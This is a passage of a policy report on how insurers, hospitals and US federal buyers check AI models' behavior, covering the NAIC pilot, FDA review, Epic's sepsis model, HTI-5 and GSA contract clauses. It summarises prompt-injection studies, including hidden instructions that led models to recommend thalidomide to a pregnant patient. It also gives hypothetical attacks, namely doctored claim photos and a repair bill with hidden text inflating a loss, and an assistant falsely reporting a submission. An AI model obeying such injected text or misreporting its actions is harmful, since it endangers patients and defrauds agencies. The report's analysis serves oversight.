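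Imsirovic's account of current practice was less encouraging. When asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human is in the loop. Most said this in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation. Most of the agents insurers had deployed did low-stakes work, such as answering common questions, and agentic AI was mostly in early pilots.

A finding from the same talk suggests that a list of models is a weak basis for supervision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models ten times as much computing budget on simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could likewise change the risk from a model without replacing it, by giving it more attempts, better tools or wider permissions. Exhibit C records the model's version number, which would not change if the insurer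 raised the windshield agent's limit from $800 to $8,000.

### The pilot and the industry's objections

According to the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), ten states had joined the pilot by early 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana then brought the total to twelve. From March, officials from these states met almost weekly. Some used the tool's questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The stated objectives were to find out whether the tool helps insurers explain their governance and helps regulators understand it, but did not include finding out whether any model worked.

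In December 2025, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, expected only ten insurers to take part in the pilot (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Their answers are confidential under each state's examination laws, so outsiders cannot see what the insurers wrote about their tests.

The fullest statement of the industry's case is *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025), a letter from the American Council of Life Insurers, whose 275 member companies hold 93% of the industry's assets. The council asked regulators to start with Exhibit A alone, request Exhibit C only in limited cases and drop Exhibit D entirely as "an overly burdensome manual process". It also wanted participation to be voluntary and free of penalties. A smaller edit bears directly on model behavior. One draft question covered how insurers assess the effectiveness of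 their governance framework "and individual models", and the council proposed deleting the quoted words as beyond the question's scope.

Regulators conceded some points. They limited several questions to material or direct effects, and they let an insurer offer its existing AI inventory in place of Exhibit A. Version 5.0 encourages examiners to begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer's use of AI is limited or low-risk. But regulators kept Exhibit D and the words "individual models". The council wanted the text to say that regulators "should" accept answers an insurer had given another state within the past twelve months, but it says only that they "may" accept earlier answers that are still current.

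The objection about burden is strongest against Exhibit D, which could take an insurer weeks to fill in, though an examiner would learn little from it about what a model does. Requesting the latest test report on each high-risk model would add little work for a well-run insurer, which already has those reports on file.

The changes made during the pilot mostly added paperwork. The staff's summary of version 5.0, the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, lists an explicit request for a model inventory and new questions on explainability, materiality and oversight of vendors' models. One addition does bear on the quality of tests, as it requires insurers to say whether the people who validate and test their internally developed systems are independent of the developers. Such independence is part of what bank supervisors call effective challenge.

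The working group planned two more drafts and intended to consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting, scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas. These plans predate the meeting, so they do not show whether members adopted the text. Regulators are not required to use the exhibits, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*, and adoption would not change that.

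### Colorado's test for unfair discrimination

Colorado has gone further toward measuring what insurers' models do. A 2021 state law, Senate Bill 21-169, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would have specified exactly how life insurers must test for racial differences.

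Life insurers generally do not record applicants' race, so they would first have had to estimate it. The prescribed method combines a person's surname, first name and address using Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

In a simplified case with only two groups, half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant is Black become 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The method can be useful across thousands of people even though it can be badly wrong about any one of them.

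The insurer would then have compared approval rates, allowing for factors such as age, tobacco use and the size of the policy. A gap required further work only if it was both statistically significant and at least five percentage points. Suppose an insurer approves 88% of 8,000 white applicants and 82% of 2,000 Black applicants. Leaving the other factors aside, the standard error of the difference is

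√(0.88 × 0.12 / 8,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 2,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

The six-point gap is more than six standard errors and exceeds the threshold, so the insurer would have to find out which outside data contributed to it. If the insurer had approved 85% of the Black applicants, the gap would be three points, which is still more than three standard errors but below the threshold. The insurer would not have to investigate further, even though it would have turned down about 60 more Black applicants than at the white approval rate. The draft had a similar test for premiums, with a threshold of 5%.

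This is a behavior test, like a bank's outcomes analysis, and the draft specified in advance which numbers would call for action. But the insurer would have done the testing, and state regulators would have read the report.

The draft had not become a final rule by late 2025. The regulation in force since November 2023 covers governance and risk management. It first applied to life insurers, and an October 2025 amendment extended it to auto and health insurers. Insurers under the regulation must document their testing for unfair discrimination, including the method, the results and what they did about any problems, and report to the state on their compliance. Exhibit C does not require the results. But each insurer still chooses its own method and decides how large a gap is too large.

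### How many insurers test for bias

The NAIC also surveyed health insurers about their AI, and in results published in 2025, 84% of 93 companies said they used AI or machine learning. The survey is widely cited as finding that nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test their models for bias. That figure is best treated as rough, partly because it could mean a third of all respondents, about 31 companies, or a third of those using AI, about 26. The answers are also self-reported, and a company that compares approval rates by race every quarter and one that once asked its vendor about bias might both say that they test.

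Bias testing does not cover hostile inputs or deception. Colorado's method compares groups of ordinary applicants, so an agent that treats every group equally may still pay claims supported by doctored photos.

A newer proposal may go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 2026) reported that insurers in the state would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. Such a mechanism could limit the losses from a successful attack on the windshield agent once somebody noticed it. The insurer would still have to send the agent doctored photos itself to learn beforehand whether the attack would succeed.

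## Hospitals: medical-device review, transparency rules and local testing

In health care, the type of product determines whether a hospital gets a check of the model's behavior or only of the vendor's processes. Before a developer can sell AI software that counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence of how well it performs. A program that drafts doctors' notes usually isn't a device, so a hospital buying one relies on contracts, security certificates and any tests of its own. Hospitals will also soon have less information about these products, because in October 2026 the federal government repealed a rule that made many vendors disclose how they had built and tested their models.

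### What the FDA reviews

The FDA authorizes a device for an intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who uses it. Most developers of AI devices have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The developer tests the device, and the FDA reviews the results.

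The FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo pathway in 2018. The software reads photographs of the retina and decides whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten sites and compared the software's answers with those of expert graders. The researchers decided in advance that, to pass, the software had to correctly identify 85% of the people with the disease and 82.5% of those without it. It correctly identified 173 of 198 people with the disease (87%) and 556 of 621 without it (90%).

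The software passed, though not by much. With 198 sick patients, the standard error of the first figure is

√(0.874 × 0.126 / 198) ≈ 2.4 percentage points,

so the true rate could well be a little below 85%. Even so, bank and insurance examiners ask for nothing as strict as a test of the finished product on new patients, with a pass mark fixed beforehand.

The authorization covered adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specified the camera. A clinic that used the software with another camera, or to look for glaucoma, could not rely on the trial's results. The evidence for other AI devices is often weaker. Many developers test on stored images from past patients, which can show whether the software classifies an image correctly but not whether a clinic's staff can take a usable one.

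A developer generally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for software that improves every few months, so in 2022 Congress allowed "predetermined change control plans". The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result it will require, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. For example, the maker of software that reads retinal images might plan to support a second camera, test the new version on 500 set-aside images, and release it only if it still detects at least 85% of disease cases. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release a version that passes without a new submission.

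This handles new versions much better than anything banks or insurers have, because someone outside the company has agreed to the test before anyone knows the result. But it depends on the developer knowing what will change. A company that builds its product on another company's language model may learn of a new version only when that company announces it, and can't say in advance how the new version will behave.

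Device review also focuses on accuracy in the intended use. Since 2023, developers of internet-connected devices have had to submit cybersecurity plans as well, but these mainly cover finding and patching software flaws. A plan could be adequate without anyone having tested the device for prompt injection.

### What falls outside device review

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Administrative software, such as billing and scheduling, is one. Some software that helps clinicians make decisions is another, if it meets four conditions, which two law firms' notes set out: Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In short:

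1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

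The fourth condition in effect substitutes a doctor's judgment for a test. This is reasonable for a program that recommends a drug and cites the guideline, because the doctor can look the guideline up. It is less reasonable for a language model, because the model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, and a tired doctor with six minutes per patient may not check it.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on these conditions. The agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* adds that this leniency extends to certain prediction software, and that the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software the same day. Software covered by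 the leniency may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements against it. Software meant for patients and caregivers generally remains a device, according to the training company CITI Program.

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. They also point out that the FDA's commissioner presented the revisions as promoting AI innovation, though neither document published that day specifically mentions AI.

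Note-writing assistants are among the most common uses of language models in hospitals. They listen to a visit and draft the note for the doctor to sign. Vendors sell them as documentation tools, which keeps them out of device review as long as they don't diagnose or recommend treatment. Their mistakes can still hurt patients. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the draft reads "no known allergies", the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. An assistant might also record that the lungs were clear when the doctor never listened to them.

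### Privacy contracts and security certificates

For a product like this, the only document the hospital must have is a business associate agreement, a privacy contract that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires when a vendor handles patients' records for a hospital. The vendor promises to use the records only as the contract allows, protect them, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the records when the contract ends, where feasible. Hospitals usually ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate too.

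A vendor can keep all of these promises even if its assistant leaves a patient's allergies out of a note, because HIPAA restricts who can see the note and has little bearing on whether the assistant wrote it correctly.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure in this area involved a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital records software, supplied the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it although Epic had not put it through FDA review. It was not a language model, and no attacker was involved.

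*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in the Michigan test.

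They also counted alerts at a cutoff within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about one alert in eight was correct. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital before testing it. Tuning the cutoff would have changed the number of alerts but not the area under the curve of 0.63, which already covers every possible cutoff. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have helped, and Epic later reworked the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had relied on billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical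 criteria.

The study covers one hospital system and a model that Epic has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about sepsis alerts in 2026. It does give hospitals a strong reason not to assume a vendor's accuracy figure will hold at their own sites. Any hospital with the model and a year of records could have run the same test, but most relied on Epic. A competitor, Prenosis, instead went through FDA review, and the agency authorized its sepsis tool through the De Novo pathway in 2024. As a result, two products for the same clinical purpose reached hospitals with very different evidence.

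### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The government responded to models like Epic's by requiring disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies records software. It has no direct power over most AI vendors, but its certification conditions reach nearly all hospitals. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

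ONC added such a condition in a rule called HTI-1. The condition applied to predictive tools that vendors supplied as part of certified software. ONC defined these tools broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each tool, which ONC called source attributes and most people called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer, the source of funding, the intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Vendors also had to manage each tool's risks and disclose how they had validated it and how well it performed.

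HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply by accurately reporting that its sepsis alert was barely better than chance. The rule might not have exposed the flaws in Epic's model either, since the card would presumably have shown Epic's own figures. But a hospital reading the card would have learned which patients the developer had used, and a committee that noticed they differed from the hospital's own patients would have had a reason to run a test.

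In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements, along with 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In a February letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

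ONC's final HTI-5 rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes the requirements that vendors disclose source attributes and manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC gave up much of the rest of its plan, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, revising seven and leaving 39 unchanged. Reed Smith had listed privacy and security among the areas the proposal would cut back, but the final rule kept the foundational requirements in both, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Federal certification of records software will therefore still cover security, but will no longer require vendors to tell hospitals how well the software's AI makes predictions.

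*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary by Nonalgorithmic, gives ONC's reasons for dropping the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that total does not show how much comes from dropping the cards.

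The first reason, that clinicians don't read the cards, is true but irrelevant. A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some explained that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

The argument that relies on other regulators is even weaker. The FDA had narrowed its own oversight of decision support nine months earlier, and many tools inside records software were never medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals, not their vendors, to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This will be harder without the vendor's description of the training data, and the rule does not cover a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

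Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again with every update. A good argument for having had a rule is that a single rural hospital may not get these facts by asking, although a chain of fifty hospitals probably will.

### How many hospitals run their own tests

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the vendor of their records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had tested them for bias on such data.

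So about two in five users had not repeated even the basic check that revealed problems with Epic's model. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test. The hospitals reported this themselves, and the survey did not define what counts as a test. One hospital may have compared 40,000 predictions with patients' outcomes, as Michigan did, while another looked through a few dozen charts. The survey also predates HTI-1's disclosures, so it can't show whether they led to more testing.

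The survey asked about predictive models, which are easier to test than note-writing assistants. A hospital can test a sepsis alert by waiting to see which patients develop sepsis, but testing a note-writing assistant requires someone to listen to the recording and compare it with the draft line by line.

### Errors and attacks in clinical language models

Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that does not exist, and gave them to six language models. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*, they counted how often each model repeated the invented detail or built on it.

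The rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Adding an instruction to use only clinically validated information lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and lowered the rate for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 53% to 23%. A hospital that buys a product built on one of these models could therefore see very different results depending on a few lines of vendor instructions it has never read, so a developer's test of the bare model is a poor guide to the finished product.

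The invented details imitate ordinary accidents, such as a typing error or a wrong entry copied from an old chart. Lee, Jun, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate attacks in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated conversations between patients and commercial models, and in half the conversations they inserted hidden instructions meant to make the model recommend something unsafe. The attacks succeeded in 94% of those conversations. In some, the model recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

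By late 2026, developers had replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date. Neither study tested a product as a hospital would install it. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital cannot learn how much better from a HIPAA contract or a security certificate. It could not have learned this from an HTI-1 card either, because the card's 31 facts did not include resistance to attack.

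### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The main private effort to fill the gap began in June 2025, when the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). They planned to reach more than 80% of American health care organizations. Accreditation matters to hospitals because they usually qualify for Medicare payments through it.

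The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published their guidance in September 2025. Its seven elements include governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It covers many of the tools that the FDA does not regulate, including software for documentation, scheduling, billing codes and prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment). But Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that the guidance is not intended to validate the tools themselves, and the publishers describe it as "initial" and "high-level".

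Some of the advice does concern behavior. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, summarizes the part on risk and bias, which recommends that hospitals ask vendors for model cards and data on bias, test tools on local data and repeat bias audits regularly. This is good advice, but nine months after the article appeared, ONC dropped the rule that made many vendors produce the cards.

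The Joint Commission followed in 2026 with a voluntary certificate, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, and CHAI published playbooks to help hospitals prepare for it. One of the standards' five areas is monitoring, evaluating and validating AI performance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certificate recognizes the hospital's governance and practices, and that the program does not evaluate individual products or suitable uses for them.

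The hospital certification is much like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, except that the auditor examines the buyer instead of the vendor. It has some value, because a hospital with a committee, a budget and a written duty to test is more likely to test. But a certified hospital could still use an assistant that leaves out allergies if it monitors the tool only by asking doctors each year whether they are satisfied.

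### Small hospitals and shared laboratories

One objection to local testing is that small hospitals cannot do it. Many rural hospitals have 25 beds or fewer and no data scientist. In June 2026, HHS leaders summarized responses to an earlier request for information on AI and said the health care sector wanted help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

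One version of the objection is statistical, and it is only partly right. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions a year and the same 7% rate of sepsis as Michigan, which gives it 70 cases. If an alert catches a third of them, the standard error is

√(0.33 × 0.67 / 70) ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

That is imprecise, but easily good enough to tell a model that catches 33% of cases from one that catches 80%. Bias is harder to test. If 7 of the 70 patients are Black, the standard error for that group is about 18 points, and the hospital could not distinguish a fair model from a badly biased one. Small numbers therefore justify pooling data for bias tests, but they don't justify skipping the check on overall accuracy. The lack of staff is a more serious obstacle, since someone has to extract the scores, review the charts and know how to act on the results.

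*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues, 2024) proposed shared laboratories that would use data from many hospitals to test models and report how they perform for different groups of patients. One good test could serve hundreds of buyers, much as one SOC 2 audit does, except that the laboratory would run the model. Officials from the FDA and ONC co-wrote the article, and CHAI took up the idea.

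One of opponents' two main objections is political and concerns who would run the laboratories. Large technology companies and leading academic hospitals belong to CHAI, and in 2024 Republican members of the House of Representatives warned the FDA that such companies could influence the assessment of their competitors. A start-up with a better sepsis alert has good reason to worry if its rival's partners grade it. Rules on ownership and published test methods could reduce this problem, but someone would have to enforce them.

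The scientific objection to laboratory testing is harder to answer. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina, Thakur and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's performance depends on each hospital's patients, equipment and habits, and changes over time. A model that does well in a laboratory may not do well in a rural emergency room, just as Epic's figures did not hold in Michigan. Shah and Pencina co-wrote both articles, so they evidently consider the two approaches compatible. A laboratory can reject models that fail everywhere and try attacks that few hospitals know how to stage, but each hospital still has to find out whether the model works on its own patients.

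Even a small hospital can check its software locally by counting how often staff overrule it. A Medicare pilot in six states, where vendors use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, shows what such a count can reveal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

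That figure is not quite an error rate, because Medicare leaves refusals to human clinicians and the AI may have been passing on doubtful cases as intended. A hospital should be just as careful when it counts how often doctors correct an AI assistant's drafts. If they correct 5%, the other 95% may be accurate, or the doctors may be signing them without reading them. To find out, the hospital could give a few doctors drafts with planted errors and see how many they catch.

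## US federal purchasing: cloud authorization and contract terms

Federal agencies are unusual among regulated buyers because their purchasing rules set conditions on a language model's answers. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral, and a contract clause in force since October 2026 lets the government run its own tests on a model. But most of the evidence these rules require comes from vendors, and FedRAMP, the government's long-standing security review of cloud services, doesn't cover the model's answers.

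### What FedRAMP assessors test

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which also negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through.

Suppose an agency that lends to small businesses after disasters wants a chat assistant. Business owners would ask it about deadlines and upload repair bills, and loan officers would use it to summarize the files.

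An independent assessor examines the vendor's security controls, which come from a federal catalog and cover areas such as logins, encryption, software patches and backups. For many services, testers also try to break in. An agency official then reads the results and decides whether to accept the risk. After authorization, the agency reviews the vendor's monthly and yearly reports. This process is stricter than a SOC 2 report because the government chooses the controls and can refuse authorization.

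The break-in attempts test how the cloud service around the model holds up under attack. A tester might try to reach another agency's loan files from an ordinary account. Authorization does not depend on testing the model itself, for example by uploading a repair bill with hidden text that tells the assistant to report a $4,000 loss as $40,000. FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) explains that authorization concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality". Agencies have to evaluate that themselves.

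This division of work is sensible if the agency does its part. But a busy program office may hear that an assistant is "FedRAMP authorized" and mistake this for approval of the assistant's answers.

### From benchmarks to model cards

FedRAMP once planned to use test scores, but only to decide which services to review first. An October 2023 executive order had required it to prioritize generative AI. Under the January 2024 draft, up to three services of each kind (chat, coding help and image generation) could move near the front of the queue.

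To qualify, a vendor would have named a public benchmark, reported its model's score and explained why the benchmark was relevant to the product. FedRAMP planned to set each threshold at the top quarter of the benchmark's leaderboard. The seven benchmarks for chat services included MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (picking the most likely ending for a passage) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Vendors could attest to their own scores, and an independent assessor's attestation was optional.

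This would have been a behavior test with a pass mark, but a poor one for the loan agency. The benchmarks measured knowledge, reasoning and coding, so a model could score in the top quarter and still follow the hidden instructions in a repair bill. The application form also asked for ratings of the underlying algorithm, from which a buyer could learn little about the finished assistant. FedRAMP acknowledged in the draft that the scores determined eligibility for priority and did not assess a service's overall quality.

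FedRAMP's final framework, released in June 2024, replaced the benchmarks with model cards. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) attributes the change to customer feedback, including more than 200 public comments on the draft. GSA called the cards "industry-standard" but did not explain what commenters had found wrong with the benchmarks.

There were good reasons to doubt the test thresholds. Test questions leak into training data, and models were improving so fast that a threshold set in 2024 would have been easy to pass a year later. But FedRAMP had already allowed for updating the thresholds, and it could have looked for better tests. Replacing the thresholds with a model card removed the pass mark, so a vendor that wrote the card could no longer fall short because of what its model did.

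The practical loss was small, since a vendor below the threshold would only have waited in the ordinary queue. The direction matters more, because FedRAMP's next set of criteria had no model card either. On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to AI chat services that federal workers would use routinely. A service had to meet five criteria:

- It has business features such as single sign-on, access by job role and real-time analytics.
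- It keeps each customer's data separate and protected, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.
- It can meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, a faster authorization route, within two months.

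None of these criteria concerns what the chat service answers. The demand criterion comes closest, because agencies presumably don't ask for a product their staff find useless, but staff can like an assistant's drafts without having tested it against attacks. The first service on the list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which was scheduled to finish an authorization at the "Low" security level by early November 2025.

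### Truthfulness and neutrality as conditions of purchase

The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles".

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma.

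The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for agencies, issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025. According to a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the guidance imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on contractors and directed agencies to revise their procurement policies. Agencies had until March 2026 to do so.

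The memorandum has two levels of documentation. The minimum for a language model is:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources that help users operate the product properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that needs more for its intended use can ask for enhanced documentation:

- what the developer did during and after training that affects the accuracy or slant of answers, including standing instructions to the model
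- evaluations of the model, including tests for bias, with methods and results
- the controls that a customer can set for its own staff
- changes that companies other than the developer have made to the model.

The vendor supplies all of this. A vendor that resells or builds on another company's model has to get much of the material from the developer. The executive order had pointed OMB toward documents, because it lets vendors meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations.

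The government makes two properties of a model's behavior a condition of purchase but accepts the vendor's own evaluation of them. A vendor can report every result honestly and still choose easy questions. For example, the developer of the loan assistant's model might report 96% accuracy on general-knowledge questions, when the agency wants to know whether the assistant gives a bakery owner the right deadline for a flood loan. The developer has probably never tested that, and the agency has the correct answers.

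A practical argument for self-evaluation is that developers know their models best, and a small agency may have nobody who can design a test. The enhanced documents would also help an agency check a model, because it could repeat a vendor's test if it knew the method. But the minimum documents are enough for a purchase that nobody examines closely, and one of them, the reporting channel, works only after a user recognizes a bad answer.

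Neutrality is harder to test than truthfulness, whoever runs the test. An agency could ask the assistant for letters supporting and opposing mandatory flood insurance, and compare how often it refuses or adds warnings. This would catch obvious bias, but it wouldn't show whether a summary of flood risk research is neutral, because people who disagree about the policy will often disagree about the summary.

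The two principles also leave out much of what a careful buyer would test, including resistance to prompt injection and misuse. They do cover some deception. For example, if an owner asks whether the assistant submitted an application and it says yes after the submission failed, it has answered a factual question untruthfully.

A separate OMB memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The loan assistant might not count as high-impact while it only answers questions, but it might once loan officers start denying applications mainly on the basis of its summaries.

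### The March draft of GSA's contract clause

GSA then drafted contract clause 552.239-7001, which would have let the government check a vendor's claims directly. GSA published the first version on March 6, 2026, shortly after the government's public break with the AI developer Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

Much of GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) dealt with who owns the government's data and what a vendor may do with it. Under the behavioral terms near the end, the government could run automated assessments "at any time using its own benchmarks" for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. Vendors had to supply the tools to run the benchmarks automatically.

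This right was stronger because it let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", meaning the loan assistant with the agency's own instructions and documents attached. The benchmarks also counted as Government Data, which vendors may not use for training, so the data rules would have helped keep the test questions out of the next model. The government did not have to show vendors the questions.

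If the assistant performed poorly, the agency could suspend it until the vendor fixed the problem. If the agency ended the contract because the vendor violated the unbiased AI principles, the vendor had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system. A safety failure alone could lead to suspension, but the rule on removal costs did not include such failures.

The terms would have given the government a right to test for safety, but also a way to override some of the safeguards it was testing. They barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", although vendors did not have to retrain a model or change its weights to comply. A refusal trained into the model could therefore have stayed, while a separate filter that blocked, say, requests for help writing malware might have had to be removed.

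### Which terms survived

GSA published its revision on June 17 and issued the final text around the end of September. The June revision kept rules on model behavior as well as data, although its title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", mentions only data.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept | Right to automated assessments kept |
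| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | Ban on embedding ideological judgments removed |
| Notice of weaker safeguards or less truthful answers | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Kept | 7-day notice kept |
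| Suspension | Until the problem is fixed | Kept | At any time |
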